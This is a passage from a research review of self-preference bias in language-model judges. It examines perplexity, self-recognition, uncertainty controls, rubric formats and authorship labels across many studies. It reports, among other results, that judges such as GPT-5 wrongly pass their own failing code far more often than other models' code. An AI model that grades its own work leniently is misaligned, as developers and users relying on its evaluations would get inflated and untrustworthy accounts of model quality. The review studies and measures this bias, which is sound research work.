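Completeness also explained much of the general preference for machine-written passages, and preferring complete passages is often reasonable. The retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages to a fixed length, often in the middle of a thought, while the models' passages were complete. When Tan and colleagues cut the machine-written passages in the same way, the preference fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B on one set of questions.

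### The case for perplexity

A shared preference needs its own explanation, and one candidate is predictability. Wataoka and Takahashi, who proposed the perplexity explanation in 2024, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Eight of the models that had written answers also judged the pairs, so the researchers could compare the models' verdicts with people's votes.

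Self-preference here is the rate at which a model agrees with votes for its own answer, minus the rate at which it agrees with votes against it. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answer and 42.5% of the votes against it. The difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models. Three older open models had slightly negative scores, meaning that they undervalued their own answers.

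GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias. People preferred its answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in only 278. If 6% of the votes are mistakes, almost half of the votes against GPT-4 are mistakes, because it won so many pairs. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 55% of the votes against it, and would score about 0.44 despite having no bias.

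The evidence on perplexity doesn't depend on that score. Wataoka and Takahashi calculated how predictable each answer was to the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference between the two answers, and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose perplexity values were unavailable. Four of the remaining six judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did the same when judging answers by other models.

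They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. If recognition itself matters, a judge should pick its own answer more often than an equally predictable answer by another model. Four of the six judges picked the two about equally often, so for them authorship seemed to add little once perplexity was accounted for.

This is good evidence against a large effect of recognition in those four models, but they are small chatbots from 2023. GPT-4, the model with the highest self-preference score, is missing from the analysis. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, also rated predictable text higher than people did but slightly underrated its own answers, so a preference for predictable text does not always lead to self-preference. Nobody changed the perplexity of an answer while keeping everything else fixed, so the judges could have been responding to a related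 property, such as a conventional structure.

### Self-preference on tasks with checkable answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins compared perplexity and recognition in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote answers and then judged everyone's. A judge saw one answer and one requirement at a time and decided whether the answer met it. The researchers used three sets of tasks:

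- IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each requirement is a test that the code must pass.
- HealthBench has medical conversations with more subjective requirements. Here the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard.

Their bias ratio considers only requirements that an answer fails:

$$\text{Bias ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

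A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward its own failures and other models' failures. GPT-5's code failed 337 of the LiveCodeBench tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that it would pass 128 of them, or 38%. It made the same mistake on an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was about 20. Most ratios were much lower. Llama 4 Scout, for example, wrongly judged 79% of its own failures and 68% of other models' failures as passing, for a ratio of 1.17.

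A strong model's mistakes may be hard for any judge to notice. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12. Shared belief is harder to rule out. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code and may then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, whether or not it recognizes the code as its own.

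The table lists the bias ratios for nine open-weight judges, split by whether the judge labeled the answer as its own and, separately, by perplexity. The last column covers only the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, because few of a judge's own answers fell into the other three quarters.

| Task | Own answers the judge recognized | Own answers it did not recognize | Lowest-perplexity quarter |
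|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio would be close to 1 among equally predictable answers. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.48, so something else seems to matter for code. This evidence isn't strong, because the 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61, and a quarter is a broad group in which the judge's own code could still be the most predictable. On the other two tasks, there was almost no self-preference among the lowest-perplexity answers.

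The difference between 1.88 and 0.72 may be weaker evidence for recognition than it looks, because recognition alone doesn't explain the lower number. If recognition causes the leniency, a judge should treat its own unrecognized code like anyone else's, and the ratio should be about 1. A ratio of 0.72 means the judges were stricter with that code. The quality heuristic could explain this, since a judge that claims code that looks correct and disowns code with obvious faults would also fail the code it disowns.

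Other results also suggest that recognition isn't the only cause. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for their shortest answers to 5.32 for their longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a ratio of about 6 for its own code and about 9 for GPT-5's. Correct self-recognition can't explain the second figure. A majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

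### Can recognition matter if the model can't report it?

When asked directly, many models are bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 100 texts each at two lengths. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one. Since a model had written only a tenth of them, it could score 90% by always answering no. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words.

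In another test, the models picked the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as chance. For the longer texts, nearly 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their explanations, some models often associated good writing with a few famous developers and named one of those, which may explain the imbalance.

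Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and suggest familiar style instead. Their results weaken the idea that a judge consciously identifies its own text and then rewards it. But a model can answer wrongly about authorship for reasons other than failing to recognize its text. Some of GPT-5's "no" answers resulted from caution about claiming a text without certainty, and others from treating "gpt-5" as an invented name. Bai and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models not to claim their own writing. They did not measure whether the same models preferred their own texts.

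The results also depend on how the question is worded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognize their own text, that training could greatly improve this ability, and that it was correlated with self-preference. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition, because the models picked the answer they judged best.

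The drop in entropy that G. and Lindsey measured suggests that a model can also react to its own text without saying so. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drop occurred even when the text appeared in the user's message, where a judge's candidates usually appear. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

G. and Lindsey studied Llama's explicit reports by letting it answer a question and then replacing its stored internal representation of the question with that of a related one. This changed whether Llama said that someone else had started its answer, even though the answer was the same. The effect came from the part of the replacement outside the signals that track surprise.

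Unlike Llama, a judge that reads a finished text in a new conversation cannot draw on an earlier intention about what to write, which may be one reason why direct questions work so badly.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on models' internal activity to identify the summaries of news articles each model had written. For Llama models, perplexity did not reliably indicate authorship when the original prompt was missing, so the internal activity seems to contain information about authorship that perplexity misses. But the models may not use that information when they judge text.

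*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark their own messages in a conversation. But the mark depends on where text appears in the chat, and it also appears on text that someone else wrote and placed in the model's turn. It would therefore be of little use to a judge model comparing two anonymous candidates in a user's message.

A judge's recognition of its own text could affect its verdict even if the judge can't report it, but this effect is hard to distinguish from a preference for predictable text. The clearest sign of it would be a judge favoring its own text over equally predictable text by others. The four judges that Wataoka and Takahashi tested showed almost no such preference, but the LiveCodeBench results suggest that newer judges may show some for code.

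### Human and machine competitors

These studies used different competitors, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Evidence | What the judge's own text competes with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin, using the data of Laurito and colleagues | Human text | Large shared preference, own-model premium of about 2 points |
| Tan and colleagues | Human text from Wikipedia | Large shared preference, own-model premium of about 7 points |
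| Wataoka and Takahashi | Other models' text | Little effect of authorship at equal perplexity |
| Pombal and colleagues | Other models' text | Leniency toward own and related models' failures, especially in code |
| Bai and colleagues | Other models' text | Poor recognition when asked |

When a model judges its own text against a person's, the taste for machine style that models share and any extra preference for its own output both favor its own text. The shared taste is so strong that a small extra preference is hard to detect. When another model wrote the competing text, the shared taste mostly cancels out, and the extra preference is easier to detect. A judge can therefore favor machine text mainly because of its style and still give its own model an unfair advantage over other models.

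When the competing text is human-written, the evidence points to a preference that models share. Judge models that had written none of the machine text preferred it to human text about as strongly as the model that wrote it did. The judges could still have mistaken other models' text for their own, but the results of Bai and colleagues make this less likely. Most of the models they tested rarely identified any text as their own, even though models had written all of it.

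Whether perplexity causes the shared taste is less certain, because Wataoka and Takahashi compared only chatbots' answers. If judges reward whatever is predictable to them, each should slightly favor its own text, which is usually the most predictable. Żatuchin found only a small extra preference for a judge's own text, which is compatible with this explanation only if other models' prose is much closer to the judge's own in predictability than human prose is. In G. and Lindsey's measurements, models of about 70 billion parameters were more uncertain on other models' answers than on their own by 0.1 to 0.4 nats, a unit of entropy. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference between its own answers and ordinary web text was about 1.7 nats. The comparison is rough because the web text also had a different format. The results fit the perplexity explanation, but they would fit equally well if all models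 preferred the same style regardless of its predictability.

When judges compare text from competing models, reasonable evidence suggests that some favor their own or related models' text, particularly when they check code. Recognition, shared belief and the greater predictability of a model's own text could each contribute, and none of these studies separates all three. Bai and colleagues tested whether models can tell their own text from other models' text, but not whether they can tell it from a person's.

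## What if the judge is unsure rather than partial?

Researchers usually look for self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer is worse, because choosing it is a mistake only in those cases. On tasks with checkable answers, these are the questions the judge got wrong. A judge that is unsure about these questions will often pick its own wrong answer even if it doesn't favor itself.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

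In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The tasks were math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (MBPP+). Self-preference was deserved when only the judge's own answer was right. The harmful rate is how often a judge picked its own answer when only the other model's was right.

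Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution in these math pairs, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But when its solution was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because Qwen was rarely wrong. On math and knowledge questions, more accurate models also tended to have higher harmful rates, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

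Another possible explanation is selection. A model that solves most problems fails only on the hardest ones, so a strong judge's harmful rate comes from a small set of unusually difficult questions. Guessing alone can't push the rate above 50%, but a tempting mistake can, because a judge that made the mistake may also accept it in anyone else's solution.

Researchers could avoid this selection by looking at all pairs, but a judge's errors partly cancel out there. Roytburg and colleagues show this by splitting a judge's overall bias into two parts:

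$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-d)$$

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, d is how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs, and h, the harmful rate, is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. If a is 0.8, d is 0.9 and h is 0.5, the judge gains 10 points of undeserved credit and loses 8 points of deserved credit. Its overall bias is then only 2 points, even though it picks its own answer in half of the pairs where that answer is worse. Researchers therefore need to study h separately, and they need some way to allow for hard questions.

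### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. It works in four steps:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a competing model got right.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and average the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model, keep the same right answer as the competitor, and ask again. If several models qualify as substitutes, average the results.
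4. Subtract the substitute's probability from the probability for the judge's own answer, and average the difference over all the questions.

A judge that is merely bad at these questions should vote for the two wrong answers about equally often, so the difference should be near zero. For open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, the researchers used verdicts from other language models to decide which answer was worse.

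They applied the control to the experiments of four earlier studies. In one of them, Llama 4 Scout judged answers to reading-comprehension questions about long stories from the QuALITY test. It voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, and for the substitutes' wrong answers with an average probability of 28.8%, a difference of 6.5 points. About 82% of its apparent self-preference therefore remained when none of the answers was its own. The control doesn't change how often Scout votes for its own wrong answers, so it doesn't make Scout a better judge.

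| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for a substitute's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, story questions | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, story questions | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
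| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Votes for the substitutes matched an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure equals the unweighted average over the 50 combinations of judge and task that remain when news summaries are excluded. Judges that preferred the substitutes to their own answers count as more than 100%. If they were capped at 100%, the average would be about 85%.

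An average this high can hide large differences between judges. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answer. On math, only two of the eleven judges showed one, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the 72B result rests on about 20 questions. On the knowledge questions, seven of eleven did, and on both translation and truthfulness, all three judges did. The remaining preference was often largest in the bigger models. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B started at similar rates, 39.1% and 43.5%, but their differences were 6.8 and 22.9 points.

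### What the control removes

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the matched part to uncertainty, because judges' uncertainty about their own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with their uncertainty about the substitutes' wrong answers. But the control removes anything that raises votes for both wrong answers, including a misconception the judge holds confidently. The safer conclusion is that most of the measured effect doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

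The control also removes the effect of any general preference for machine-written text, because a language model wrote the substitute too. It can therefore show that judges have little extra preference for their own model's text, but not whether they favor machine text over human text. It doesn't affect the finding by Laurito and colleagues of a large preference for machine-written product descriptions.

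Substitutes can also differ from the judge's answer in quality. On news summaries, GPT-4 voted for the substitutes 18 to 23 points more often than for its own summaries, possibly because the substitutes were better. They came from strong models such as DeepSeek-V3, and although the substitute and GPT-4's summary had both lost to the same competitor, one may have lost only narrowly. Answers to math problems are easier to match for quality, though one wrong solution can still be more convincing than another.

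When a substitute reaches a different wrong answer from the judge's, the judge may prefer its own because it agrees with the conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over math, knowledge and programming, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own answers by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own. Agreement with the final answer can't explain the results for the three judges that favored their own answers. The remaining possible explanations are recognition, familiar wording or agreement with the steps of the argument.

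### Does the bias persist at equal difficulty?

The results in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* are harder to attribute to uncertainty. On programming problems, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. They then grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. If GPT-5 passed its own failures only because they were harder to spot, that ratio should fall to about 1 among programs that were equally hard to judge.

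| Judge | All programs | 50–60% of verdicts correct | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed far above 1 in three of the four bands. Difficulty matters, since 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. But it doesn't explain most of GPT-5's leniency. On medical conversations, where the ratio was already lower, comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality reduced it from 1.54 to 1.38.

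These results conflict less with those of Roytburg and colleagues than the headline figures suggest. GPT-5 wrongly passed unrelated models' failures only 5% as often as its own. Llama 4 Maverick did so 74% as often, which is much closer to what Roytburg and colleagues found. Their judges were mostly Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, whereas the most extreme ratios in the programming results came from the two OpenAI models.

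Equal average difficulty is also an imperfect control, because a program that is easy for most judges can be hard for one. Shared belief could have this effect even when Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both models failed, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. All eight judges favored their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

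This method rules out differences in quality, but uncertainty can still produce the pattern if some judges are less reliable than others. Suppose the four strongest models rank every answer correctly and the four weakest rank at random. None of them is biased, yet all eight would appear to favor their own answers, by 1.1 positions on average. The strongest model puts its own answer first, while the random judges put it in the middle on average. The reliable judges put the weakest model's answer last, while that model's own random ranking puts it in the middle on average. Real judges of this caliber surely differ much less in reliability, so uncertainty probably explains only part of the 1.22 positions. A substitute-answer control would help show how much.

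### Scoring separate dimensions

If uncertainty leads judges to fall back on a vague overall impression, a more structured question might help. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this after measuring self-preference in 20 models on 100 everyday tasks. They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Human experts who sorted cases chosen to be close agreed with this classification 79.8% of the time.

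They counted how often each judge picked its own answer in both orders when the other answer was equally good. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored other models and three were close to neutral.

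An unsure judge can look fair on this measure. Llama 3.2 3B firmly picked its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the baseline answer equally rarely, so its bias was almost zero. To catch this, Yang and colleagues also tested judges on pairs with an obvious winner, where this model was right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The baseline adjusts for how consistent a judge is but not for how much other judges like the same answers, so a model with a widely popular style could appear to favor itself.

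The remedy was to make the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices as the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression but should have less influence on a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate. Yang and colleagues tried it on four of the models with the highest bias, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that average came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average fall for the other three was less than 20%.

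Some of the improvement could come from less consistent verdicts. Suppose the new format made a random 30% of LongCat-Flash-Chat's firm choices depend on the order of the answers. Its rate for its own answers would fall from 74.1% to 51.9% and its baseline from 43.4% to 30.4%, so its measured bias would drop by 30% even though its preferences hadn't changed. The judges still did well on pairs with an obvious winner, but that doesn't show how consistent they were on close ones. The results for separate dimensions are promising for such a simple change to the prompt, but they come from four judges, three of which kept most of their bias.

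### Criteria instead of a head-to-head choice

A judge can also check each answer alone against a list of requirements. Pombal and colleagues compared four formats on IFEval, whose rules a program can check. Given the same requirements each time, the judge checked them one at a time, checked them all at once, gave a single score for the number satisfied, or chose the better of two answers. Self-preference was clearly strongest when the judge chose between two answers. It was about equally strong whether the judge assessed requirements separately or gave a single score, so avoiding a direct comparison seems to matter more than separating the requirements.

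Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can spot its own answer more easily when it sees both together. Uncertainty may be another reason, because a slight leaning can decide the winner when two answers are close. When the judge scores separate criteria instead, both answers can get the same score. When judges overrated their own losing answers in this format, they scored them as ties in 88–98% of cases and as wins in the rest.

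GPT-5's leniency toward its own code shows that clear criteria don't remove the preference. Ansari and colleagues also found self-preference both with and without five scoring criteria, although their judges ranked the answers against one another in both cases. The subject of a criterion may matter too. In the medical conversations, judges were particularly lenient toward themselves on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. The estimate for communication is very uncertain, as the increase in the odds could be from 1.1 to 38 times.

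Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree reduced self-preference further on the tasks with checkable rules. This is a natural remedy for uncertainty, because disagreement often means a criterion is hard to apply. But the hard criteria may be the ones that separate good models from very good ones. This remedy also leaves in any criteria on which all the judges make the same mistake.

### Reasoning before the verdict

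Asking a judge to reason before it answers should help if its verdicts are careless or uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges worked through the comparison step by step, and was lowest in models trained to reason at length. The relative improvement was larger on math and programming than on knowledge questions, where there is less to work out.

But they measured only how often judges picked their own wrong answers, so a judge that got better at spotting everyone's mistakes would also seem less biased. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of step-by-step reasoning with substitute answers. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B's votes for its own wrong programs fell by 18 points with reasoning, from 45.0% to 27.0%. Its votes for the substitutes' wrong programs also fell, from 38.4% to 26.1%, so about 12 of the 18 points reflect fewer errors in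 general and only about 6 reflect less favoritism.

Reducing a judge's errors is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will be equally strict with all models, which a developer needs to rank them fairly. A remedy can even make a judge less partial while increasing some of its errors. On knowledge questions, reasoning slightly raised Llama 3.3 70B's votes for its own wrong answers, from 65.4% to 68.2%, but its preference for them over the substitutes' wrong answers fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. Without the control, reasoning would appear to have made this judge more biased.

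Reasoning had inconsistent effects across models and tasks. The preference for the judge's own answers over substitutes shrank for all five judges on knowledge questions and for four of five on programming. On math it grew for three of five, and for Qwen2.5-14B it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of comparisons, so small changes mean little, but a shift as large as Qwen2.5-14B's is hard to explain that way.

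Other studies found no benefit. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned while checking rules. GPT-5's bias ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, but the margins of error were too wide to show a trend. Claude's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.63 at high effort, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

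However, the ratio can rise even when a judge improves. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 36% of its own failures and 36% of other models', and reasoning cuts these rates to 16% and 10%. The judge now makes far fewer mistakes about its own work, but the ratio of the first rate to the second has risen from 1 to 1.6. Researchers need to report the two rates separately, before and after the change, to tell whether a remedy reduces error, favoritism or both.

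## Does hiding who wrote the text help?

A judge can learn who wrote a text from a label (such as a name, a filename or a statement about the use of AI) or from clues in the writing. Hiding the label doesn't remove the clues in the writing.

Most of the experiments described so far used unlabeled texts. The models that favored machine-written product descriptions in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues saw no author names, and neither did the judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. These experiments measure the preference that remains when authorship is hidden. To find out how much hiding authorship reduces the preference, researchers have to add labels and vary them independently of the text.

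### Labels on material without a prose style

Chae and colleagues did this with material that contains no model's prose. They used a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. Because all the models picked from the same sentences, phrasing couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. But their choices differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

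The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. That average fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on every quality.

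Excluding such judges makes sense because a judge that gives everything nearly the same score will overrate weak selections, which looks like self-preference if its own selections are weak. But an average near zero can hide differences between judges. When the analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect vary among them, the average was again 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect varied considerably between judges. Some may still favor their own selections while others undervalue theirs.

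For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two similar scores when neither had a label. The judge then scored each selection individually twice, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Average score when labeled as the judge's own | Average score when labeled as another model's |
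|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by about 0.43 points, whoever made the selection. Each row compares identical selections, so quality, recognition and familiarity can't explain the difference between the columns. A model's reputation can't explain it either, because the labels don't name any model. The similarity between the two rows mainly confirms that the matching worked, since the judges had already scored the paired selections about equally.

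Compared with the unlabeled scores, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges, and the "another model" label lowered them by 0.28. About two-thirds of the gap between the two labels is therefore a penalty on other models' work. However, Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's.

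Chae and colleagues repeated the labeling experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. So the label also affects scores for full-length texts, although the effect is smaller and doesn't always favor the text labeled as the judge's own.

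### What the judge knows about itself

A label with a model's name can cause self-preference only if the judge identifies that name as its own. Lehr and colleagues discovered by accident that some models fail to do this. They asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of two language models. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o's answers favored "GPT" over "Gemini" 98% of the time. Through the programming interface (API), which most researchers use, the figure was 53%, no different from chance. This is probably because the website gives the model hidden instructions that identify it as ChatGPT, and the API does not.

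Lehr and colleagues then added a one-line instruction about the model's identity. GPT-4o favored "GPT" 94% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% of the time when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. When told it was ChatGPT, it only stopped favoring its real name. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not make GPT-4o favor "GPT" in the same way, so mentioning the name doesn't by itself explain the effect.

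Assigned identities also affected practical judgements. In one test, the models rated applicants for a marketing job who had praised one language model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave the applicant who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was assigned the Gemini identity, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The models favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots. By one measure, their ratings favored the matching option 65.6% of the time, and still 64.9% of the time in tests where they were instructed to be neutral and unbiased.

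None of these experiments asked a model to judge prose, so they don't show how strongly an assigned identity would affect a choice between two summaries. But they show that hiding authorship can involve more than deleting a byline. An applicant's remark about using Claude could work as a label, and so could a line in the instructions telling the judge which model it is.

### Real names carry reputations

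The names of well-known models also affect which text a model prefers. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles and then chose the best post for each title. They made these choices without labels, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

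| Judge | Chose its own post, no labels | Chose its own post, true names |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% |

The name "Claude" generally helped a post, and the name "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. When Gemini's own posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. Hiding the names would therefore make Claude choose its own posts less often, but would make Gemini choose its own four times as often. With only ten titles and three judges, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a change as large as Gemini's is unlikely to be due to chance.

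The effect of false names also depended on the format of the question. They shifted the choice of a best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted separate ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12.

### Expert, human and machine labels

Labels can also describe the type of author without naming anyone. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached such labels to pairs of answers to factual questions and to pairs of short stories, all written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of each kind. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the better label.

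Both judges preferred texts labeled as human to texts labeled as machine-written. Swapping these labels changed GPT-4o's choice rate by 4 percentage points on factual answers and 16 points on stories, and Gemini's by 6 and 22 points. The word "expert" had a stronger effect than "human" in the one comparison that tested it. Texts labeled as coming from an "unknown source" did worst, even against texts labeled as machine-written. Anyone who hides authorship should therefore leave the label out, or at least label every candidate the same way, because marking only some texts as unknown could put those texts at a disadvantage.

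*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that stories labelled as human-written had an advantage of 7 to 45 points over stories labelled as machine-written. The judges mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their explanations. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check whether labels affect its judgments, and swapping the labels on the same texts is a much better test.

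Other experiments suggest that a machine label lowers models' ratings more than a human label raises them. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate how far they trusted answers to 150 health questions. The models rated the same answer lower when it was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by a human. When the label was a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]", the ratings were closer to those under the human label.

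The newest judges respond less predictably to authorship labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three of them to score four documents Popov had written without AI, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_ChatGPT". When the filename included a chatbot's name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the documents an average of 0.09 points out of 10 lower than when it included a human name or no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. None of the three consistently gave a large bonus to its own developer's name.

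The effects on single documents were larger than the small averages suggest. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when it was labelled with Claude's name than with the names of rival chatbots, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. With only four documents, it is hard to tell what causes such differences. But a small average effect doesn't show that labels are harmless for the person whose text is being judged.

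### When hiding the label backfires

If models score text lower when it is labeled as machine-written, hiding the label would increase their preference for machine-written text. In the largest experiment in *The human-authorship halo*, 14 models compared literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with machine-written passages in the same styles. They chose the machine-written passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 54.5% of the time when there were no labels.

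Whether that makes the verdicts worse depends on what else affects them. Suppose a human text and a machine text are equally good. Let f be the boost the machine text gets from its style, and p the penalty from its label. The machine text's undeserved advantage is f − p with the label and f without it. Hiding the label brings the verdict closer to the truth only if

$$|f - p| > f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 2f$$

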